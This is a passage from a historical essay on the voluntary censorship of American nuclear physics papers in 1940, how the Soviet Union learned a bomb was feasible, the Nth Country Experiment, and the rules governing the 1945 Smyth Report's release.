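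The best figure for the number of papers the system stopped is 18. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that in March 1946 Tate sent for publication 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. They included two letters from Berkeley, submitted in January and March 1941, that reported the discovery of plutonium. The figure is a minimum because it covers only one journal, and it leaves out everything that the referees read and let through. A fuller count would have to come from the letters between Breit and Tate in the American Physical Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*.

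The number of papers involved was probably never large, because physicists soon had few to submit. Most American physicists were absorbed in war work, and the Smyth Report says that referrals to the committee fell almost to nothing, though the arrangement still formally existed in June 1945. This makes it hard to judge how well the procedure would have worked over several years with researchers who were still free to choose their research and eager to publish.

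The censorship itself was not secret. TIME reported that the Academy and the Research Council had announced it for all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because it was short of open research to print. Any foreign subscriber could notice the change, and Soviet physicists eventually drew conclusions from the lack of published research.

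### The letter from Berkeley

The 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* included "Radioactive Element 93", a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, neptunium. This was the first step in the process Turner had predicted, and it supported the theory that Szilard had persuaded him to keep out of the same journal less than three weeks earlier.

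McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen what their work had to do with fission, so they were not defying anyone by publishing. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit by showing sceptics what an uncensored journal could reveal.

The episode raises a problem for any system that relies on authors and editors to pick out the papers that need review. The Smyth Report says that editors forwarded papers when they had doubts. An editor who read this letter as chemistry about a new element would have had no doubts about it. The Academy's history describes a wider rule, under which journals agreed to submit all papers on uranium or on other research that bore on national defence. That rule would have caught the letter, because a reader can recognize uranium in a title without understanding what follows from the result. However,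 it also requires referees to read many harmless papers. Breit's scheme was only just starting when the June issue came out, so the letter's publication does not prove that the committee would have missed it once it was working.

McMillan and Abelson's letter reported a measurement and did not mention bombs. A reader still had to work out, as Turner had, that neptunium would decay into another new element and that this element would be a nuclear explosive. Physicists elsewhere were able to reach that idea without Turner. In July 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who worked on the German project in Berlin, argued in a secret report that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element, which he expected to be element 93. McMillan and Abelson had found that element 93 decays within days, which makes it useless as a stored fuel, so the mistake suggests that von Weizsäcker had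 reached his idea without their letter. In Britain, Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium in a letter of 28 December 1940, by which time he could have read the Berkeley letter.

If that reading is right, withholding Turner's paper kept its central idea from German physicists for about seven weeks. Withholding it may still have been worthwhile, because a secret report by one theorist reaches a few officials, while Turner's letter, printed next to a Berkeley experiment that confirmed its first step, would have shown the idea to every nuclear physicist who read the journal.

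### Did the carbon figure affect the war?

Weart's largest claim is that the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed" if the physicists had published the carbon measurement. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed a substantial share of neutrons. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen set out the result in a secret report of 20 January 1941. According to Weart, the Germans then gave up carbon and relied on deuterium, in the form of heavy water, but never got enough of it. A published American figure would have shown them that something was wrong with their measurement.

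The argument is plausible, because a wrong measurement made in secret has few critics. But Weart's version relies heavily on one number, Bothe's figure, and there are reasons to think the German decision rested on more than that.

Industrial graphite contains impurities, and even traces of boron absorb enough neutrons to spoil a measurement of how much the carbon itself absorbs. In 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported on how to detect boron and cadmium in carbon, so at least some German physicists understood that purer graphite might behave better. The army's weapons office then seems to have compared the costs of graphite and heavy water. Purifying enough graphite looked expensive, while a plant in occupied Norway was already making heavy water. If cost decided the matter, a correct absorption figure from New York would have removed an error without making pure graphite any cheaper.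 It could still have changed the army's choice by showing that money spent on purification would not be wasted. Heavy water was also a good moderator, so choosing it was reasonable until the supply ran short.

The Americans had the carbon figure in the spring of 1940 but did not have a bomb until the summer of 1945, a little more than five years later. If German physicists had read the figure in June 1940 and then worked at exactly the American pace, they would have finished in about September 1945, four months after Germany surrendered.

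That comparison is somewhat unfair to Weart, because the Americans wasted much of the first year and a half. By November 1941 they had approved sixteen uranium contracts worth about $300,000, and they made most of the real effort in the three and a half years after that. A government that committed itself fully in the summer of 1940 might have been faster. But it would have had to spend on the American scale, in the middle of a war, for a weapon that its own physicists did not expect soon. A published figure for carbon would have been one argument for spending that much, but probably not the deciding one.

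The claim holds up only with Weart's "might conceivably" left in. A more modest estimate is that publication would have given the Germans a better chance of building a working reactor before the end of the war. But Weart also records that withholding the figure left friendly and neutral physicists making the same mistake about carbon as the Germans. The French team, which had escaped to England, preferred deuterium, and the British followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Soviet scientists also did not take carbon seriously at first.

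### Why physicists agreed in 1940

The war changed what physicists thought they owed one another. Lawrence's letter is direct evidence, since he dated his own change of mind to the previous six months. Pegram reversed himself in about a year. The evidence on carbon and plutonium was also more alarming than anything available in the spring of 1939, so the danger that Fermi had put at ten per cent now looked much more likely, at least to those who had seen the new results.

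The war also made secrecy easier to arrange. In 1939 it had required an agreement among laboratories in at least four countries, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end it. By June 1940 British and French physicists had already stopped publishing on fission for reasons of their own, so a French competitor could no longer publish first. That left the United States, where nuclear physicists sent nearly all their important papers to one journal, Tate's Physical Review. An author who withheld a result no longer had to trust every rival laboratory to do the same, only Tate and perhaps a few other editors to hold back his rivals' papers as well.

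It also mattered who organized the effort. Joliot had received a telegram from two émigrés with marginal positions in the Columbia department, while American editors received letters from a professor writing for a committee of the National Research Council. The message was much the same, and Szilard had done more than anyone to shape it, but he was not on the committee, and his name might well have hurt. In mid-June he and Fermi attended a meeting of a technical group advising Briggs on uranium. By Szilard's account, Briggs told them that he would dissolve the group when the meeting ended, because if the research failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of men who were not American citizens of long standing.

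Finally, authors had some assurance about credit. The 1939 scheme had offered a dated manuscript, and Breit's committee, a body with some standing, could add a promise of eventual publication. That promise held for the discoverers of plutonium. Most of the papers on Tate's list, including the two letters of 1941, appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, reproduces the note that the journal printed with another withheld plutonium letter later that year. The note gave the original date of receipt and said that the authors had voluntarily withheld the letter until the end of the war and had cut the text to meet declassification rules. McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, who led the plutonium work, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

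Nobody had offered in 1940 to accept cuts. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, told Tate in April 1946 that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised Tate to ask the official in charge of declassification as a precaution, because the Espionage Act might apply. Szilard fared worse than the chemists. He had voluntarily held back his reactor paper before the government funded the work, but in August 1946 he wrote to Tate that the army had asked him not to publish it for the time being.

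## How rivals learned that a bomb was possible

American physicists censored their journals in 1940 with Germany in mind, but among rivals, the Soviet Union learned the most despite the censorship. Soviet physicists read the published research, and some noticed when it stopped appearing. Soviet agents sent secret reports from Britain and the United States. Then, in August 1945, everyone heard about Hiroshima. These sources provided different information, and the Soviet government responded to them very unevenly.

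### What existence and route are worth to a rival

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a rival knows that a bomb is possible. Suppose that a project costs 10, pays 30 if a bomb is possible and nothing if it is not, and has a 0.2 chance of being possible. Its expected value is

0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4,

so a government that goes by expected value should leave it alone. Once somebody else has succeeded, the chance is 1 and the value is 30 − 10 = +20. The rival still knows nothing about how to build a bomb, but the project is now clearly worth starting. The break-even chance is one third, so even a doubtful report can be enough to tip the decision.

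Knowing which approach works saves time. Suppose there are five equally likely approaches, only one works, and each takes two years to try. A team that tries them in turn finishes after 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years, or six on average. If it already knows the right one, it finishes in two. Even learning that two of the five don't work cuts the average to four years. A rich country can avoid the wait by trying all five at once, but it then has to pay for all of them.

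These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the option of starting small. If a study costing 1 could settle whether a bomb is possible, it would be worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = +3 even at the original odds. Doubt is therefore a reason to delay building the factories, but a poor reason to do nothing. The Soviet project spent almost three years at roughly the study stage.

### Open papers

The paper on critical mass that Peierls had hesitated over in June 1939 mattered more than he expected. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist at Birmingham, used it to work out what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235. They found that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather than the tons estimated earlier, and reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government.

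The published paper had meanwhile reached Leningrad, where Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton were studying chain reactions. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that it prompted their own work on critical mass, and that they stressed how important it had been to them. In 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need ten kilograms. That July the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to check Frisch and Peierls's argument, put the figure at 25 pounds, or about eleven kilograms.

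Peierls had judged the paper safe because he was thinking of ordinary uranium. But his method worked just as well for uranium-235, which nobody had yet separated in quantity. A referee reading the paper in 1939 would probably have passed it too. The paper had little practical effect in the Soviet Union. Zeldovich and Khariton belonged to an institute that specialized in chain reactions and might well have managed without Peierls. Germany invaded in June 1941 before they could publish their result, and the research largely stopped.

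Other Soviet scientists had already used openly published papers to try to interest the government in nuclear energy. In July 1940 three senior members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the deputy head of the government, Nikolai Bulganin, that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on it and spending huge sums, though American spending had barely begun. The Kharkov physicist Victor Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relied on recent studies, "most of them published abroad", to argue that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. He thought uranium-235 would very likely work as a powerful explosive, and he asked for a special laboratory where physicists could work with engineers and chemists.

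In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the economist Vladimir Shamberg writes that officials practically ignored an earlier bomb proposal from Maslov's group and a similar appeal from the director of Zeldovich and Khariton's institute. Most Soviet specialists thought that practical use of nuclear energy was at least 15 or 20 years away. They had learned from open papers that a bomb might be possible in principle, but the government needed to know whether anyone could build one soon, which it could not learn from those papers.

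### Silence and Flerov's letter

In the popular version of the story, the missing papers revealed the secret. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant in 1942. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary notice, says that he came across some new foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build its own.

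Flerov did all of this, but he had begun earlier and he wrote to several people. According to *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, he got leave to travel to Kazan in late 1941 and spoke about military uses of nuclear energy to colleagues from his old institute. They were reserved, as was the institute's director, Abram Ioffe. In the spring and summer of 1942 Flerov appealed to Stalin, to Stalin's secretary, and to Sergei Kaftanov, who represented science on the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort. According to Shamberg's summary of the letter to Stalin, Flerov argued that nuclear weapons would revolutionize military technology and that it would be a disaster if other countries developed them first.

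Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, also noticed the gap. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether nuclear energy had any practical prospects, and the question went to him. Khlopin pointed out that Western publications had almost ceased over the past year, which he thought was the only reason to believe that other countries took the work seriously and were doing it in secret. He still considered a military use during the current war very unlikely. Flerov had also inferred from the gap that the work was secret, but he reached the opposite conclusion about what the Soviet Union should do.

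How much silence reveals depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a foreign country has a secret uranium project, and that such a project would certainly stop the papers. In peacetime, papers might stop for some other reason only one time in twenty. Silence then raises the chance of a project to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83 per cent.

In wartime, physicists leave for work on radar or mines, and papers might stop half the time anyway. The same silence then raises the chance only to

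0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent.

A foreign reader who inferred a secret Soviet bomb project from the absence of Soviet fission papers in the winter of 1941 would have been wrong. Soviet fission research had stopped because the institutes moved east and the physicists took up more urgent tasks. Igor Kurchatov, who would later direct the bomb project, was working to protect ships from magnetic mines.

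The silence was more useful for directing spies. Leonid Kvasnikov, who headed the scientific section of Soviet foreign intelligence, also noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on uranium. Breit's censorship had kept the results from him, but he could infer from it what to look for. Shamberg records that Kvasnikov asked the service's heads of station in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find the laboratories doing the work.

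Accounts differ on whether Flerov's letter started the Soviet project. Kaftanov later recalled that the letter and material from military intelligence had prompted him to approach Ioffe, and that the two men then signed a short note to the State Defence Committee proposing a research centre on atomic weapons. *Атомная эра* treats that note as the basis of the order that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. Holloway explains the decision without Flerov, saying that information about German work had reached Stalin and that Ioffe drafted the directive. Shamberg thinks that the letter to Stalin was not decisive and only added to a pile of intelligence reports.

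These accounts can be reconciled. Flerov probably influenced the decision more through Kaftanov than through Stalin, and Kaftanov also had intelligence reports. Kaftanov's recollection was published in 1985, more than forty years later, so it is weak evidence of how much Flerov and the reports each mattered. Khlopin's reply suggests that silence alone would not have been enough, since he noticed it and still advised that nothing would come of the work during the war.

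The wording of the order also shows how little Moscow had settled by then. Stalin required the Academy to resume research on whether uranium fission could be used at all, and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. This was the small study referred to in the calculation above.

### The MAUD report and Klaus Fuchs

By the time Stalin signed that order, Moscow had held a good answer to his question for almost a year. The MAUD Committee had concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was possible and would take about two to three years. Churchill approved a British bomb project based on its report. The British shared the report with American scientists, and that October Roosevelt agreed to explore the idea. By Holloway's account, the report reached Moscow the same month through John Cairncross, a Soviet agent recruited at Cambridge in the 1930s. Shamberg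 credits another of the Cambridge recruits, Donald Maclean, with a September message from London reporting that British experts thought a bomb could be ready in two years.

Holloway gives two reasons why Moscow did nothing: the German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who controlled foreign intelligence, suspected that the Cambridge agents' material was too good and might be a trap. Shamberg adds that Stalin dismissed the early reports as disinformation meant to draw scarce resources away from the war.

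The two reasons work differently in the calculation. Distrust lowers the probability of success. Suppose that the report proves a bomb possible if it is genuine, and that if it is false the chance stays at 0.2. A government that thinks there is just one chance in six that the report is genuine then reaches

1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 1/3,

the break-even point. On these numbers Beria would have had to be almost certain of a trap, so distrust by itself is a weak explanation. The German advance lowered the payoff. A bomb three years away was worth little to a government that might lose its capital within weeks, and if the payoff is below 10, the project is not worth starting even when success is certain. Britain and the United States could read the same report and expect the war to last long enough for a bomb to matter.

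The intelligence reports eventually changed minds in the Soviet Union. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that people there had previously assumed nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

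Espionage also revealed plutonium as a route to a bomb. In late March 1943, according to *Атомная эра*, Kurchatov realized from intelligence material that the Soviet programme should include plutonium. By July he had added reactors to make it. Turner had agreed to keep the same idea out of the *Physical Review* in 1940, almost three years before Kurchatov acted on it. Kurchatov could have worked out the idea from the letter that McMillan and Abelson did publish, but he apparently had not.

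The physicists now had a plausible route but still few people. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74, of whom 25 were scientists. He knew of a vast effort abroad, and that September he complained to Beria that Soviet work on uranium remained "completely unsatisfactory", in a letter printed in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). In May 1945 he and Beria asked for about 400 more staff, still a modest request.

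Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, passed technical details to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists already knew from other intelligence that plutonium would undergo fission. They had no samples to measure, and learned from Fuchs that some plutonium nuclei split without being struck by a neutron, which makes a plutonium weapon harder to design. Fuchs also gave them a fairly full description of the plutonium bomb tested in July 1945, and Kurchatov and Khariton based their first design on it. Khariton told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

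Fuchs's material spared the Soviets much of the design work, but they still had to make the plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that about a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The first plutonium production reactor later had to shut down for a year. Kurchatov had hoped to finish the bomb in 1947, but the test took place in August 1949, four years after he had a working design to copy.

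### Hiroshima: feasibility or urgency?

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb worked. This was news to the German physicists whom the British were holding at Farm Hall, a country house. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, did not believe the report when he heard it on the BBC at six o'clock. By nine o'clock the group had accepted it, and they began to work out how the bomb had been made and how much material it would need. Heisenberg was still unclear about the amount.

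Stalin, by contrast, already had intelligence reports. Shortly before the American test in July, Soviet intelligence told Beria to expect a plutonium device with a yield equivalent to about 5,000 tons of TNT, though it got the date slightly wrong. Yet the Soviet project stayed small until 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin signed a decree that put it under a special committee of nine, two of them scientists, and created a directorate to build the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

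Even Stalin arguably learned something about feasibility from Hiroshima. He and Beria had suspected in 1941 that their spies' reports might be false, but nobody could have faked the destruction of a city. The explosion was also bigger than Soviet intelligence had led them to expect. Beria's later behaviour suggests that he had little trust in documents or experts. When Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 Soviet test, he drove to find a physicist who had watched American explosions in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

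The evidence for urgency is stronger. Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon during the Potsdam conference. Three Soviet participants in the conference wrote in their memoirs that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project or of American plans to use the bomb to shape the peace. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he regards Hiroshima as a political shock to Stalin, even though Stalin knew a great deal about the weapon. Stalin brought forward his attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim what the Allies had promised him.

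Suppose that the intelligence had already raised the chance of success to 0.9. The project was then worth 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17, and removing the last doubt raised its value only to 20. If a rival's monopoly also doubled the payoff to 60, the value rose to 50, so most of the increase came from the payoff. The chance of 0.9 fits Kurchatov's view better than Beria's, and if the political leaders were more doubtful, they learned more about feasibility from Hiroshima. Hiroshima's effect is also hard to isolate because the United States published the Smyth Report, which Soviet engineers put to good use, eight days before the decree.

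### The Nth Country Experiment

Hiroshima showed every other government, too, that a bomb was possible. In the 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build one. The rules for what the Smyth Report could include had rested partly on a guess about what competent scientists could work out for themselves, and the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested a similar question. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the aim as finding out whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background and no classified information could produce a credible design.

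Livermore began in May 1964 with two physicists who had recently completed their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both working part-time. Robert Selden joined in March 1965 and worked on it full-time, and Pipkorn left the following year. The rules were these:

- The physicists could use any unclassified source but had to avoid all contact with classified material.
- They wrote down every technical question for a committee of laboratory staff, who answered in writing and reported the results of hypothetical experiments.
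- They assumed that their country could make any material into any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the problem.

The committee communicated only in writing because a raised eyebrow might have shown the physicists that they were on the right track. The physicists found clues anyway. Once, a secretary hurried round collecting notices for a seminar that had gone out before anyone declassified them. The physicists learned more from this than they would have from the notice alone, because they concluded that the isotope discussed in it was important to the laboratory.

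They chose the harder of the two basic types of fission bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. They submitted their report in December 1966, and the laboratory ran a hypothetical test in April 1967. The design had taken about three person-years. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, Dobson recalled being told afterwards that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

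James Frank, who edited the summary report, did not think this result meant that any three physicists could have designed a bomb, though it is often read that way. His reason was that Livermore selected its recruits strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Two Livermore reviewers also found that the yield was extremely sensitive to quantities the designers had little firm information about, and called the designers' confidence in the predicted yield unwarranted. The designers themselves saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

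The experiment can't show how much it helped just to know that a bomb was possible. The designers said they had two advantages over the wartime physicists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Dobson also knew at the start that there were two ways to assemble a bomb and that both uranium and plutonium had been used. To separate these effects, Livermore would have needed a second team with the same published research but no knowledge of Hiroshima, which was impossible by 1964.

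A paper design also leaves out most of the work. Wellerstein's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) argues that designing a bomb is nothing compared with producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The summary report estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Frank doubted that even stolen blueprints would pass on much of the necessary understanding. The Soviet Union, with the resources of a great power, still took four years to copy the American design.

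Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had used only open sources, but the law treated their design as secret from the moment they produced it. When the Department of Energy later released the summary report, its reviewers withheld the technical details and the list of published works the three had read.

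## The Smyth Report and its rules for release

The Soviet Union got some of its information about the American bomb from the American government. On the weekend after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published the history of the Manhattan Project that Smyth had been preparing since 1944. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other secret weapon whose makers released a history of it within days of its first use. Some supporters of publication wanted to tell the public as much as possible, and others as little as possible.

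### Informed citizens and a fixed line

Members of the project discussed a public report long before there was a bomb. In his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled discussing one with the physicist Arthur Compton in the autumn of 1943 and with James Conant soon afterwards. Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and the engineer Vannevar Bush were the project's senior scientific administrators. Smyth got the assignment in March 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, Bush and Conant told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that September that the government would have to publish the essential scientific facts once it had used the bomb. They also wanted the scientists to get credit by name.

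Smyth (1945), in the preface to the *Smyth Report*, argued that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can act wisely only if they have the facts. Because he did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb works, he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else. In a passage that the University of Utah quotes, he called the need for public debate "one reason for the release of this report".

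Groves, by contrast, wrote in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the government could release, and that nobody should ask project staff for more. Anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. By Wellerstein's figure, about half a million people had worked on the project at some time, and many would soon return to ordinary life unsure of what they could say. Once the report was out, the rule was that they could talk about anything in it and had to treat everything else as secret.

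Groves had learned at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, that total silence can backfire. When he tried to stop the local press from printing anything about the site, reporters with no official information found out a good deal on their own. Reporters who got even a small official story tended to file it away and stop looking.

By August 1945 security had become the decisive argument for publishing. Stimson wrote in his diary entry for 1 August that the draft, at about two hundred pages, was far too long for him to read (transcribed in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). He understood its aim was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists". He and his advisers would all have preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of preventing such statements. Groves, whom Stimson thought very conservative, swayed him, having decided that a careful official account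 was the lesser evil. Scientists who believed in openness had got the report written, but their argument alone would probably not have got it released.

### Drafting, cuts and approval

Smyth wrote most of the report at Princeton in early 1945. According to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025), War Department guards sat outside his office while he worked and watched his safe after he went home. The project practised compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information their task required. Smyth had belonged to groups that security rules barred from communicating with each other, and he joked about "not being legally allowed to talk to myself". He needed an exception to write the history, and the heads of the main sites had instructions to give him nearly complete information.

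Smyth planned to write everything down first and let others cut it later, but he soon began censoring himself. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, quotes the letter of 1 February 1945 that Smyth sent with a draft of the Los Alamos chapter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. Smyth had left out nearly all the numerical constants because he thought they would add little for readers and might force him to revise the whole text before publication.

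On 6 April he wrote again and listed what Groves and Conant wanted changed:

- The approaches that Los Alamos had tried in designing the weapon had to go, though a general statement of the problem could stay.
- The metallurgy and a good deal of the chemistry also had to go, because the average scientist could not do such work without materials that he had no way of getting.
- The nuclear physics could stay.
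- The report should name more people.

Groves wanted more names in the report because he feared that scientists and contractors who felt slighted would give away secrets while claiming credit in public. Breit's committee had also used credit to persuade scientists to keep quiet in 1940.

Oppenheimer disliked the chapter, but almost all his corrections concerned subjects that the censors then removed. The published version hardly goes beyond April 1943, more than two years before the first test. Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. Groves also sent it by courier to senior members of the project, some of whom had only a few hours to read it.

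The British had a say because they were partners in the project. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists working on it, could not see why the Americans wanted to publish such a document, and the draft alarmed him. Groves and Conant persuaded him that an official account might be necessary to keep the most important facts secret.

Truman made the final decision. The Truman Library's *Daily Appointments of Harry S. Truman* lists his meeting with Stimson, Bush, Conant, Groves and others on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. His diary (Truman Library transcript, 1945) describes the meeting under 10 August, but the visitors before and after it match the appointments for the ninth. Bush remembered that Truman heard the arguments on both sides, stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered the release. Truman explained in his diary that "so many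 fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it". The day before the meeting, the *New York Times* had published an incorrect prediction, by a scientist with past connections to the project, that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years.

Truman ordered the release for Sunday, 12 August. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a page by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, also gives the 12th. *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, gives the 11th. The dates refer to different stages of the release. Journalists got their copies on Saturday the 11th, and radio stations could use them from nine that evening, but newspapers had to wait until Sunday.

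Groves had kept the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, off the report's cover for security, and his staff were meant to add it with a rubber stamp at the last moment. In the rush, nobody stamped the copies for the press, so the long official subtitle became the title, and people called it the Smyth Report instead.

### The rules and three test cases

Smyth and Tolman drew up rules for what the report could include, and Conant approved them. The earliest written version is in a letter from Groves to Smyth of 21 May 1945. The rules had three categories, each with two alternatives:

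1. Either the item is important for a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States; *and*
2. either competent scientists generally know it already, or they can deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project succeeded; *or*
3. either it has no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The group could have 15 members, of whom no more than five could be senior.

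Smyth also had to leave out anything about the actual construction of a bomb.

The second half of category 2 let Smyth publish whatever foreign scientists could infer from the bomb's success at Hiroshima. But as late as 31 July someone changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced", which is much stricter because a clever physicist can deduce many things that a rival might still miss. Quist prints "can be deduced", so he was probably using an earlier version.

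The table shows how the rules apply to implosion, the method Los Alamos developed for the plutonium bomb, and to two subjects from Smyth's letter to Oppenheimer.

| Item | 1. Reason to publish | 2. Known or deducible | 3. Harmless or easy to rediscover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear physics | Yes | Yes: journals had printed much of it by 1940 | Yes: a college laboratory could do the experiments | Published |
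| Plutonium metallurgy | Yes: it is of scientific interest | No: outsiders had no plutonium to study | No: it bears on making bombs, and a college laboratory could not get the metal | Cut |
| Implosion | Yes: it was central to the work at Los Alamos | Perhaps: a good physicist might guess the idea | No: it bears directly on bombs, and making it work took a large laboratory | Cut as bomb construction |

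Implosion is the hard case because some outsiders probably guessed it. After the report came out, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar and sonar held seminars to reconstruct the physics behind it. They submitted a book in 1946, but security concerns delayed its publication until 1948. In a published reply to Graham, one member's son recalled that officials persuaded the group to drop a discussion of implosion. This is a family recollection, and the group may have had hints from other sources by then. But if they worked out the idea themselves, it arguably met the looser version of category 2, and only the ban on bomb construction kept it out of Smyth's report.

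Quist writes that an item had to satisfy all three categories. The text he prints, however, joins the last two with "or", so that the rule reads

1 and (2 or 3).

Wellerstein, who cites Groves's letter of 21 May, also treats the last two categories as alternatives. He summarizes the permitted material as already known, fairly obvious or of no real bearing on bomb production. The report's contents also fit this reading better. Smyth described in outline how the project had separated uranium-235 and made plutonium. Foreign scientists could have guessed much of that from the project's success, so it met category 2. It failed category 3, because it bore directly on making bombs and 15 people in a college laboratory could not have found out in a year whether a full-size separation plant would run. If Smyth had needed to satisfy category 3 as well, he would have had to cut most of it. Quist's "all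 three" is therefore probably a mistake, but it doesn't change any of the results in the table.

The rediscovery test in category 3 is unusual because it sets a numerical limit. An item could pass if a rival could rediscover it with no more than 15 person-years of work, or fifteen people working for a year. The Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers did that much work about every hour, though most of them were not doing research. Anything that would save a rival more than a tiny fraction of the project's total effort therefore stayed secret, unless it passed under category 2.

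The test works less well when one discovery leads to another. Suppose a result takes three steps of 15 person-years each. A rival starting from nothing would need 45 person-years, far over the limit. But each step takes only 15 once the one before it is public, so all three could be released in turn. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who reviewed papers for release after the war, described the same difficulty in 1950: each piece of information might be harmless alone and still contribute to a secret result. The effort needed also falls as open science advances. By the 1960s the Livermore physicists could produce a bomb design on paper in about three person-years, a fifth of what Smyth's rule allowed.

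### The sentence about reactor poisoning

Groves soon regretted one of the borderline decisions. When a reactor runs, some of the products of fission absorb neutrons, an effect that physicists call poisoning. Suppose that a reactor starts with *k* at 1.03 and these products come to absorb 4 per cent of the neutrons. Then *k* falls to

1.03 × 0.96 ≈ 0.99,

and the reaction dies out. Something of this kind happened unexpectedly at Hanford. Groves considered any mention of it a borderline secret, but it went into the August edition, in a sentence to the effect that an unforeseen poisoning effect had very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves then removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

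The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition in most respects but included word for word the sentence missing from that edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the translation in 1948 and reported to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail. American officials had hoped that certain references would escape notice, but Kramish thought it very unlikely that the references had. The information about poisoning, he wrote, "most certainly has been compromised".

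The Russian text does not prove that the deletion alerted anyone, though historians often tell this story as an example of a censor drawing attention to what he wanted to hide. They may be right, since Kramish found that the translators had noticed differences between the editions. But a translator who began with the August edition and corrected the text against the Princeton one might have kept the sentence only because he had already translated it. The censorship was also inconsistent, since the British official edition of 1945 and a US government reprint of 1947 both included the sentence.

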